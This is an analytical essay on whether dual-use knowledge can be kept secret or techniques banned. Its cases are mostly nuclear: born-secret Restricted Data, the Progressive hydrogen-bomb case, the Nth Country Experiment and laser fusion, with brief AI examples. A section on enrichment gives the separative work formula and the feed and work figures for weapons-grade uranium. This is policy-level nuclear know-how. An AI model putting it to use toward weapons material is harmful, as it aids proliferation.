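# Can dangerous knowledge be classified, or techniques banned, when useful and harmful methods overlap?

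## Why overlap is said to defeat bans

A technique, material or piece of knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A clear example came in 2001, when Australian scientists studying mousepox, a virus of rodents, engineered a strain that killed all the vaccinated mice and 60% of the genetically resistant ones. The work might have helped control Australia's rodent plagues, and it added to knowledge of poxviruses. But poxviruses are genetically similar enough that someone might apply the same research to one that spreads among people, such as smallpox. *Dual-use decision making*, a paper on how scientists should handle such work, dates policymakers' interest in the problem to this study and to the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States later that year.

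Governments, scientists and AI developers have responded to such cases by keeping knowledge secret or forbidding techniques. They have tried this with nuclear weapons, ciphers, pathogens, chemical weapons, hacking tools and AI models. Critics tend to object that useful and harmful methods are too close together for a clear line, and that secret knowledge soon becomes public. This objection is too vague to test because it combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and leaves unclear what the line would apply to.

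### What a rule can restrict

A rule can restrict information, techniques, materials, purposes or people. Rules on information limit who may know or publish something. US law, for example, treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone conceives it. A ban on a technique forbids a procedure, whatever it produces. Controls on materials cover the substances, organisms or machines that the procedure needs, usually by requiring a licence. Rules on purposes allow or forbid the same substance or method depending on what the holder intends to do with it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Rules on people usually work through vetted access, which means giving information or a capability only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

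The five are easy to confuse, partly because policy has moved from one to another while keeping the same vocabulary. Older dual-use policy relied on export controls, which require a licence for sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, and on legal duties for laboratories that held listed pathogens. An influential US report of 2004 then treated research itself as the source of danger, which *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology, describes as a departure from the earlier approach. The legal definition still reflects its origins in trade. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, cites the 2021 EU regulation, which defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. He points out that this definition describes things and leaves out what anyone intends to do with them.

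Philosophers disagree about what gives an object its potential for misuse. In Hähnel's terms, determinists think it is a property of the object, intentionalists think it depends wholly on the user's aims, and contextualists, including Hähnel, think it depends on both the object and the setting in which people use it. Controlling materials and techniques makes sense if the determinists are right, but if the intentionalists are, a rule on techniques has the wrong target and legislators should focus on purposes and people instead.

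The rule for any of the five can be a bright line, which permits or forbids by a fixed test without weighing the individual case, or a looser rule that sends doubtful cases to a committee. The overlap objection is most persuasive against bright lines on techniques and information, but people often state it as though all rules were bright lines.

### The premises

Set out step by step, the objection has four premises:

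1. The same methods serve both ends.
2. A line that catches the harmful uses catches many useful ones.
3. Other people rediscover secrets, or piece them together from public sources.
4. Defenders need the knowledge too.

From these the critic concludes that a ban, or a regime of secrecy, will cost more than it saves.

Many of these arguments had already appeared in a dispute in 2000. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that he shared Joy's fears, and had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, but that giving up whole fields was neither feasible nor desirable.

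The usual academic wording of the claim that the same methods serve good and harmful ends comes from Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*. They wrote that the same research can sometimes be used for harm as well as good, so a scientist who promotes health may also provide the means to kill innocent people. Kurzweil extended the point to technology as a whole. In support, he quoted the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, while conceding that readers might not accept him as an authority. Kaczynski had written that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, so society cannot discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones.

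Overlap alone proves very little. Almost anything can be used harmfully by someone who wants to, and nobody concludes that all rules are therefore hopeless. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) says a dual-use problem arises when an agent is considering a project likely to create or spread knowledge, the knowledge has both desirable and undesirable uses, and the risk of the undesirable ones is high enough that it is unclear whether the agent may go ahead. Overlap is only the second of these conditions, and the risk has to be judged separately. Miller and Selgelid (2008), who described the dilemma, held that scientists should sometimes avoid a project altogether when the potential for harmful misuse is great, so they did not infer that restriction was pointless.

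The argument relies more heavily on the claim that bans would also block useful work. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the technology. He also argued that a field such as nanotechnology can't be stopped at any single point, because it results from many unconnected projects each making their devices smaller. The US National Research Council reasoned similarly in 2004. According to Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, the council accepted that there was a case for government censorship of some biology but judged that it would hold back research and its useful applications too much, and preferred to rely on scientists' restraint. *Consent and its discontents*, a paper on the UK Biobank's store of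 health data, gives the standard example. Cheap DNA synthesis lets researchers reconstruct viral genomes and so improve treatment, but it may also bring biological weapons within reach of hostile actors. These arguments are persuasive that bans would hinder useful work, but they leave open how large that loss would be and how it compares with the harm avoided.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the rediscovery premise its most careful treatment. It uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even if the scientist stayed silent, by discovering it himself, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when a different group publishes. A related argument is that any one paper adds only a little to the public literature. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that discovery and sharing among attackers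 limit what silence achieves, but they exclude publication by other groups. They argue that if each group publishes because another will, the field itself makes publication inevitable, so a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want everyone in the field to take.

They also ask *which* attackers can rediscover what is withheld. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that holding it back was futile. The students demonstrated that people with their training could do it. Most potential wrongdoers have less skill and less computing power, so a restriction should be judged against all of them, not just the most capable.

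In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes hazards of data, such as a weapon's blueprint, from hazards of ideas. Sometimes showing that something is possible tells a capable rival most of what he needs, so a government can guard every blueprint and still reveal the main secret. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

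Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", which counts against the critics of secrecy. An adversary must search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and pointing out the most promising ones shortens that search, even if every fact involved is already in a library. "It is already public" is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these mechanisms are, so his paper gives reasons to examine each case but doesn't settle whether secrecy is justified in general.

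The remaining premise is that defenders need the knowledge too, and this varies so much by field that the premise should always be stated for a particular one. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, it depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can be distributed. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send out the repair automatically, so disclosing the flaw tends to help defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks one building at a time. For some viruses no vaccine exists. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker.

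Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing the case for openness from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. A fake voice on the telephone, for example, exploits people's habit of recognising each other by sound, which can't be fixed with a patch. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their calculation leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a negative result on security would not settle whether to publish.

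Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would push development underground and leave deadly expertise only to the least responsible practitioners, who would ignore the ban. This is plausible for work that fits in a small laboratory or on a laptop. It is less plausible for work that needs a large plant or a rare material, because such work is hard to hide.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic makes the claim about collateral cost more definite. All the figures in it are invented.

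Suppose an agency oversees 100,000 research projects, of which 100 would lead to serious harm. It cannot directly tell which ones, and can only give each project a hazard score based on its methods. The useful projects' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harmful projects' scores follow the same distribution, but with a mean of 2. The agency blocks every project that scores above a fixed cutoff.

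To catch 95 of the 100 harmful projects, the agency must set the line 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful mean, at 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. About 36.1% of the 99,900 useful projects, or roughly 36,000, also score above 0.355, so the agency stops about 380 useful projects for each harmful one. The line is better than no rule only if the harm from one harmful project outweighs the benefits of about 380 useful ones.

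If the harmful mean moves to 4 and nothing else changes, the line that catches 95 harmful projects sits at 2.355. Less than 1% of the useful projects lie above that line, so it blocks about 925 of them. The ratio of useful projects blocked to harmful projects caught falls to about 10.

| Distance between the means | Harmful projects caught | Useful projects blocked | Useful blocked per harmful caught |
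|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,300 | 45 |
| 2 | 95 | 36,000 | 380 |
| 2 | 99 | 63,000 | 630 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | less than 1 |
| 4 | 95 | 925 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 4,700 | 48 |

The critics are right that overlap makes a ban block many useful projects, but the table shows that the number also depends on how many harmful projects the ban tries to catch. With the means 2 apart, catching 95 harmful projects instead of 94 blocks about 3,300 more useful ones, far above the average of 380 per harmful project caught. An agency willing to block at most 380 useful projects to stop one harmful one would gain nothing from the line at 95, but it would gain a good deal from a looser line that caught about 70 harmful projects and blocked about 6,900 useful ones. A partial ban may therefore be worth having even when overlap makes a nearly complete one absurd.

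The rarity of harmful projects matters as much as overlap. If 1,000 of the 100,000 projects are harmful and the two bell curves stay the same, the ratio when 95% of harmful projects are caught drops from 380 to about 38. People who say the methods are too similar are often responding to how few of their users are harmful, which can change even if the methods stay just as similar.

The other premises change this calculation. If attackers would obtain half of the blocked results by some other route, each block is worth half as much and the break-even ratio doubles to about 760. If the blocked projects include the ones that defenders most need, using the value of an average useful project understates the loss. The example may also overstate the loss, because it assumes that a blocked project is wholly lost. Where the line only triggers a review, a false alarm may only delay a project by a few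 weeks, and the agency can tolerate many more of them. AI developers face the same trade-off when they decide how readily a model should refuse, but they have the advantage of being able to measure its errors.

### Two replies

The example leaves room for two answers to the objection. One is that a restriction may be justified despite the bad ratio. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that finds an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, which killed three times as many people in the twentieth century as all that century's wars. They argue that a government could then justifiably limit the findings to those who need them to develop protection, and that only an absolutist about scientific freedom would disagree.

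When the stakes are that large, blocking 380 useful projects can seem justified. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each harmful project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, or about 26 for each of the 380 useful projects blocked along with it. The ban then saves lives overall unless the average blocked project would have saved more than 26. But if the chance is one in a million, the figure falls to about 0.03 of a life, and the same ban is much harder to defend. The case for the ban therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured, so people who agree about the overlap, the science and the value of human life can still disagree about the ban.

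Evans and colleagues would restrict dangerous research, but they warn that censors everywhere justify themselves by the danger of what they suppress, and that crude cost-benefit reasoning can be used to excuse authoritarian rule. They would therefore add institutional safeguards taken from the theory of free speech, so that the official who fears the harm is not the only one judging it. Leaving the decision to scientists also risks bias, because scientists need publications for their careers and journals earn money from them. Relevant intelligence about threats may also be classified, so scientists could not legally see it.

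The other answer is to draw the line on something other than technique. The score in the example could measure another variable. If that variable sets the two groups 4 apart where technique sets them 2 apart, the number of useful projects lost falls from 380 to 10, even though the methods are as similar as before. When a chemist making medicine and a chemist making a weapon use the same reaction, that counts against banning the reaction, but not against a rule about what the product is for or who may buy the ingredients.

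Kurzweil made a version of this reply. He disagreed with Joy about what he called granularity. He rejected giving up nanotechnology as a whole but endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build physical entities able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which such machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. The guideline rules out one dangerous property and leaves the rest of the field open, while the server design lets whoever controls the server withhold the instructions needed for copying. Kurzweil noted that biology has no equivalent of the server, since organisms carry their own instructions.

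By 2005 Kurzweil and Joy agreed with each other. The US Department of Health and Human Services had placed the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed some 50 million people, in a public database. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) called this "extremely foolish". It proposed that scientists publish particular insights from the work and share the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. This was an early proposal for vetted access, in which the same information is available to some people and withheld from others. The US government's biosecurity advisers had voted unanimously for publication, and the editor of *Science* said that he would have published the paper even if they had voted against it.

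Vetted access has had a poor record in biology since then. The same advisory board reported in 2016 that efforts to confine unclassified research to those who need it were "to date unsuccessful" (quoted by Evans and colleagues). It also pointed out that the US government has no authority to order cuts in a scientific paper that it neither owns nor controls. A person's purpose may distinguish harmful from useful work almost perfectly, but a regulator who cannot observe that purpose cannot use it. Applicants can lie about their aims or change them later. Where the harmful use requires a scarce material, that material is often easier to monitor.

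### Why secrecy adds less where skill matters

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, complicates any rule on information. Published research rarely contains everything a harmful use requires. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a range, from papers that are sufficient by themselves to papers whose readers must also invest heavily in equipment and complementary knowledge.

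Secrecy protects mainly against people who are skilled enough to apply a paper's findings but not to discover them. People with less skill could not use the paper anyway, and the most expert may be able to work out the result unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Tacit knowledge raises the lower edge of this range. The more a procedure depends on hands-on skill, the fewer people a document would make dangerous, and the less a government gains by classifying it.

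The zone can widen again. Its upper edge rises if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, because almost nobody will reach the result alone. Its lower edge drops if somebody packages the skill into a tool that works at the press of a button. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that different layers of AI research help different people: a scientific insight helps groups that are nearly at the frontier, working code helps less able ones, and a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, help those who could not afford to train it. Keeping the code or the weights secret can therefore be worth much more than keeping secret the paper that describes them.

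Skill is also hard to contain. Hähnel remarks that tacit knowledge crosses borders relatively freely and escapes almost every form of control, since it travels with the people who have it. Classifying a report does not stop an engineer from taking a job abroad. A state that wants to keep that kind of knowledge needs rules about where its specialists work and whom they train.

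## Nuclear secrecy

The broadest rule on information in US law covers nuclear energy. Congress adopted it in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Quist's history of US secrecy rules, *Security Classification of Information*, that act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes that have set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

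### A whole subject made secret

The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. But a witness told the Senate committee that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress came to think that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable. Because it could find no workable way to divide the subject, Congress treated the overlap as a reason to restrict everything, whereas critics of secrecy usually treat such overlap as a reason to give up on restriction.

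The 1946 Act called the protected information Restricted Data and divided it into three categories: all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissionable material, and on the use of that material to produce power. The 1954 Act kept these categories with small changes. It added the design of weapons and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium and could be extended to fusion fuels such as tritium. A company that wants to run a power station needs much of the data in the second and third categories but has no use for weapons data.

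Most US secrets become classified when an authorized official decides that the information meets the criteria in a presidential order. Restricted Data needs no such decision. Information that fits the definition is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone conceives it, and the government can only choose whether to declassify it. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't state this explicitly, and never calls Restricted Data classified. The historian Alex Wellerstein says more cautiously that the statute was open to this interpretation, according to a Physics World review of his book *Restricted Data*.

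The definition covers "all data", including privately produced data that the government neither owns nor paid for. In 1946 this made little difference, because almost all US atomic research took place in government facilities and the government owned essentially all the fissionable material. It mattered more once private researchers entered the field. The Act lets anyone create Restricted Data but forbids them to pass it to people without clearance, and Quist points out that a researcher without clearance could be barred from possessing his own results.

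The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme until 1975, mostly enforced the rule by asking people to comply. In March 1950 *Scientific American* agreed to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, when the commission asked them to, although it had earlier given them permits for the work.

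The rules have loosened a little since then. Researchers may work openly on newer ways of separating isotopes until the work shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist describes this information as becoming secret at "adolescence" rather than at birth. Since 1998, privately generated information can be determined to be Restricted Data only by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, personally and in writing. The first such decision came in June 2001 and concerned SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers.

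### Opening the data to industry

Private companies could not have built nuclear power stations under the 1946 rules, and the 1954 Act changed the test for releasing information. Until then, the commission could declassify only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" the common defence and security. The new test let it publish whatever posed no "undue risk", which allowed it to weigh benefits against dangers. It also had to review its secrets continuously. In April 1955 it began giving vetted companies permits to see classified data on civil uses of atomic energy. This system was easier to run than later attempts at vetted access in biology, probably because the government already held the data and the fuel.

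President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme extended the policy abroad. Until then, US officials had assumed that helping a country build reactors would help it build bombs. The new policy accepted that risk and relied on safeguards, which are inspections and other checks that nobody is diverting civilian material to weapons. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, defended the change in 1965. He argued that other countries had their own uranium and scientists, and that if the United States refused to help them, other suppliers might help without asking for any assurance about how the material would be used.

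The commission and its successors declassified a great deal between 1955 and 1978, and in some cases they went too far. Quist writes that some of the released data helped weapons programmes in other countries more than expected, and India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern. Officials at the time interpreted the Act as preventing them from classifying the data again. In 1981 Congress therefore let the Department of Energy control some information that was no longer secret. When declassification cannot be reversed, a cautious official has a good reason to release nothing, because any mistake is permanent.

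### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine published in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to comply with official secrecy about the hydrogen bomb. It had asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to explain how the bomb works. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, thought official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today, Morland had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data. He pieced his account together from unclassified sources. According to EBSCO, experts agreed that it was accurate but disagreed about whether it could injure the United States.

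On 27 February the magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department's general counsel telephoned on 1 March to ask the magazine not to publish, and the next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the following day. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction later that month.

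A court order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court left a narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. Two justices would have required the government to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

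Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, held that the government had met this test. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they described past events and no specific statute had covered them. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it authorises injunctions.

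The government argued that facts from public sources can become secret when someone selects and combines them. Warren largely agreed, and he also found that some concepts in the article were not public. He was impressed by an affidavit in which Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's draft. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of inventive scientists. But he feared it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. At the time, about 26 years after the first US test, only five countries had one.

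Warren decided the case by comparing the two possible errors. A wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe an important right, though a later court could correct it, whereas a wrong ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war. Defenders of restriction in biology also argue from high stakes, and their argument has the same gap as his. Warren did not estimate how likely any country was to use the article, or how many months it would save. His finding also stretches the word "immediate". An enemy can sink a troopship the day after a newspaper prints its sailing date, but a country that read Morland's article would still have had to build the industry that Warren considered indispensable.

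The secret lasted only a few more months. In a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network, the magazine's editor said that Joe Manning, a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, had written a similar article after a week in public libraries, without any contact with *The Progressive*. The court order barred the editor from saying whether Manning was right. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that the Department of Energy classified their letter and seven newspapers then printed it. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he answered with a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

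Finally, Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published the letter, and others threatened to. The government dropped the case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November, about eight months after Warren's first order.

The lawsuit may also have helped to confirm the secret. A foreign weapons laboratory would not learn much from a freelance writer's theory, because it couldn't tell whether the theory was right. US officials removed much of that doubt when they swore that parts of the article were Secret Restricted Data. Bostrom warned of this kind of backfiring. It is hard to avoid under a born-secret rule, because the government must either ignore an accurate article or identify it as accurate.

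The case is weaker evidence that the secret had been easy to find. The lawsuit had drawn many capable people to the question, and Manning's week in the library proves little if nobody could say publicly whether his answer was correct. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, and Quist calls the case the only one in which the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, so the constitutional question stayed open. It came up again later over encryption software.

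### The Nth Country Experiment

An earlier, more careful experiment had tested whether outsiders could rediscover the secret of the simpler fission bomb. In the early 1960s US analysts worried about the "Nth country", the unknown next state to acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb for an imaginary Nth country. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, has released what survives of the official account.

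The physicists could read only unclassified publications and had to avoid contact with anything secret. They could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. To prevent accidental hints, they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort. The laboratory held a hypothetical test in April 1967 and considered the design credible. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told him the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

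Secrecy therefore could not reliably keep a basic fission design from a country with good physicists. The result may not hold for less capable groups. Frank told officials that the laboratory had selected its candidates strictly and that the three were in the top quarter of US physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of new work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, so their success does not show that the hydrogen bomb, Morland's subject, was equally easy to design.

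They did not build anything. Frank doubted that even stolen official blueprints would convey more than some basic facts, because so much of the work depends on skill and judgement. The imaginary country would also have needed plutonium, and producing it would have been the programme's largest expense. The report estimated that a reactor and the processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year to operate with a staff of several hundred.

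The participants had security clearances because anything they designed would be "born secret". Decades later, the Department of Energy still withholds their bibliography, even though anyone could read the publications it lists. Secrecy can protect more than facts, because a list of the few useful items among thousands saves a weapons designer much of the search, as Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard would predict. The National Security Archive is appealing against some of the deletions, but it finds it hard to fault the judgement that design information deserves special protection.

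### What happened to private laser fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist in California, calculated that powerful lasers might compress a tiny pellet of fuel until it fused. If he was right, a small fusion reactor might cost a few million dollars. A company called KMS Industries wanted to pay for the work. But some of the physics resembled that of the hydrogen bomb, on which Brueckner had once consulted, and in 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission told him that his research was classified and had to stop.

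Brueckner and the head of KMS, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the commissioners, who let the company continue under security rules. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner remembers a delay of only a few months and describes the commission as tough but reasonable. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression. Brueckner was upset in 1972 when government scientists, who were better placed to get their results declassified, published a paper containing ideas that classification had kept out of his own earlier work. He applied for one patent in 1970 and received it only in 1981, though secrecy may not explain the whole delay.

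KMS produced fusion reactions in the laboratory, but its original plan failed because it had initially underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand, not because of secrecy. It later worked under government contracts, and GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser* (1978) credits it with several unique contributions to making fuel targets.

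The rest of the field had to wait much longer. An official panel recommended in January 1975 that industry, universities and utilities take part in laser fusion, according to *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a historical note from LLE, a laser laboratory in Rochester. Yet significant parts of Livermore's experiments and models stayed classified until December 1993. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) describes researchers from Japan, Germany and elsewhere getting a more detailed look at the results. Nobody knows how much faster the field would have moved with that information. The harm to researchers who never saw the data is probably larger than the harm to the one company whose delay is easy to date, and much harder to measure.

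### How close reactor fuel is to weapons material

Uranium enrichment gives the overlap premise a number. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers, called tails, with less. Typical reactor fuel contains up to about 5%, and weapons material around 90%. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a standard formula:

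Separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material. Since no uranium disappears, F = P·(x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), and W = F − P.

If an enrichment plant's tails contain 0.25% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 195 kilograms of natural uranium and 208 units of separative work. One kilogram of 4.5% reactor fuel takes about 6.9 units. The share of the work already done at the fuel stage depends on how much uranium-235 the second step, from 4.5% to 90%, leaves in its own tails.

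| Uranium-235 left in the second step's leftovers | Fuel needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done in the fuel | Work remaining | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 21.1 kg | 145 units | 63 units | 70% |
| 0.711% (natural grade, reused as feed) | 23.6 kg | 162 units | 46 units | 78% |

Between 70% and 78% of the work towards weapons material is complete when uranium is ready for a power station, because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the unwanted uranium at the start. By the fuel stage, 195 kilograms of uranium have shrunk to little more than 20. Senator Edwin Johnson said in 1946 that physicists had described peacetime nuclear power as "75 percent along the way to a weapon". They were referring to plutonium, so the similar figure is a coincidence.

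A ban on enrichment would therefore deprive most power reactors of fuel, and no rule about the technique could allow the first 70% of the work while forbidding the rest. It is much easier to separate permitted from restricted material, because inspectors can measure its quantity and grade. US physical protection rules do this without requiring anyone to judge the owner's intent. They count uranium enriched to 20% or more, uranium-233 and plutonium as strategic material, and set a threshold of 5,000 grams, with each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counting as 2.5.

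### Controlling the material

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified in November 1945 that the hardest task had been obtaining the uranium or plutonium, and that building the bomb afterwards was easier. The costs in the Nth Country report are consistent with this. Enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants are also hard to hide, whereas a physicist can use a library without attracting attention.

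International safeguards rely on this difference. Governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and its inspectors check these declarations against what they find at the plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. A country can therefore know how to enrich uranium and run the machines while inspectors watch where the product goes. But inspections can give only limited warning. A government that already has a stock of reactor fuel and an enrichment plant has less than a third of the enrichment work left to do, and inspectors who check declared material may miss a hidden plant.

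Even with detailed information, making the material and the parts is hard. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book, cites the historian Michael Gordin on the first Soviet bomb. Soviet engineers sometimes had full American details, but their solder, washers and epoxies were different, so they had to establish the properties of their own materials precisely. In 1945 US officials published the Smyth report, an account of the bomb project that was available in Russian by late 1946. In Wellerstein's reading, public attention to basic physics and high-level administration helped protect the technical secrets officials valued most, those of the chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

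### Whether secrecy bought time

Defenders of nuclear secrecy can accept most of this and still argue that delay was valuable. Warren wrote in 1979 that "time itself may be very important" even if other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, suggests that born secrecy may have succeeded indirectly, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But scarce material, treaties and deterrence could explain the same facts, so we can't tell from the number of nuclear states how much of the delay came from secrecy.

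Better evidence comes from before the Act, when scientists censored themselves. From February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results on uranium fission because he feared Nazi Germany would use them. The first attempts failed, partly because he could not persuade the leading French group. But in 1940 US scientists withheld several papers, and that June a committee began to review work on fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit.

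The most important of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well as a moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks that their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the US result. This is probably the strongest case for nuclear secrecy, because German scientists could have found the result themselves but didn't for the rest of the war. It also depended on luck, since withholding the paper would have achieved nothing if the German measurement had been correct.

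In the early 1940s, a Soviet physicist inferred that US nuclear research had become secret because articles on the atomic nucleus had almost vanished from US journals. Secrecy also slowed the American project. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that rules against sharing information between groups had kept US scientists from realising in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb. Without those rules, he claimed, the United States would probably have had the weapon before the invasion of Europe. Szilard opposed the rules and his argument was speculative, but the secretary of the wartime research council, who defended them as a way to win the military's trust, also conceded that they had probably gone too far.

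Secrecy delays a weapon substantially only when the missing knowledge holds up the whole project. If a country needs several years to build its plants, and three good physicists can design a fission bomb in the meantime, hiding the design delays the weapon very little. The graphite result was different because it affected Germany's choice of reactor, and therefore how soon Germany could make plutonium. By this reasoning, the secrets most worth keeping from other governments concern the production of fissile material, and the commission was more justified in stopping the four centrifuge companies than in cutting Bethe's article. But knowledge of how to produce that material is also what a civilian fuel industry most needs.

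A group that steals its nuclear material or buys it illegally does not have to wait for plants to produce it. Designing the weapon may be what delays such a group, so a good design would save it more time than it would save a government. Selden, the last physicist to join the Livermore experiment, still worried about such groups after the attacks of September 2001. He thought terrorists could build a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

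## Controls on cryptography

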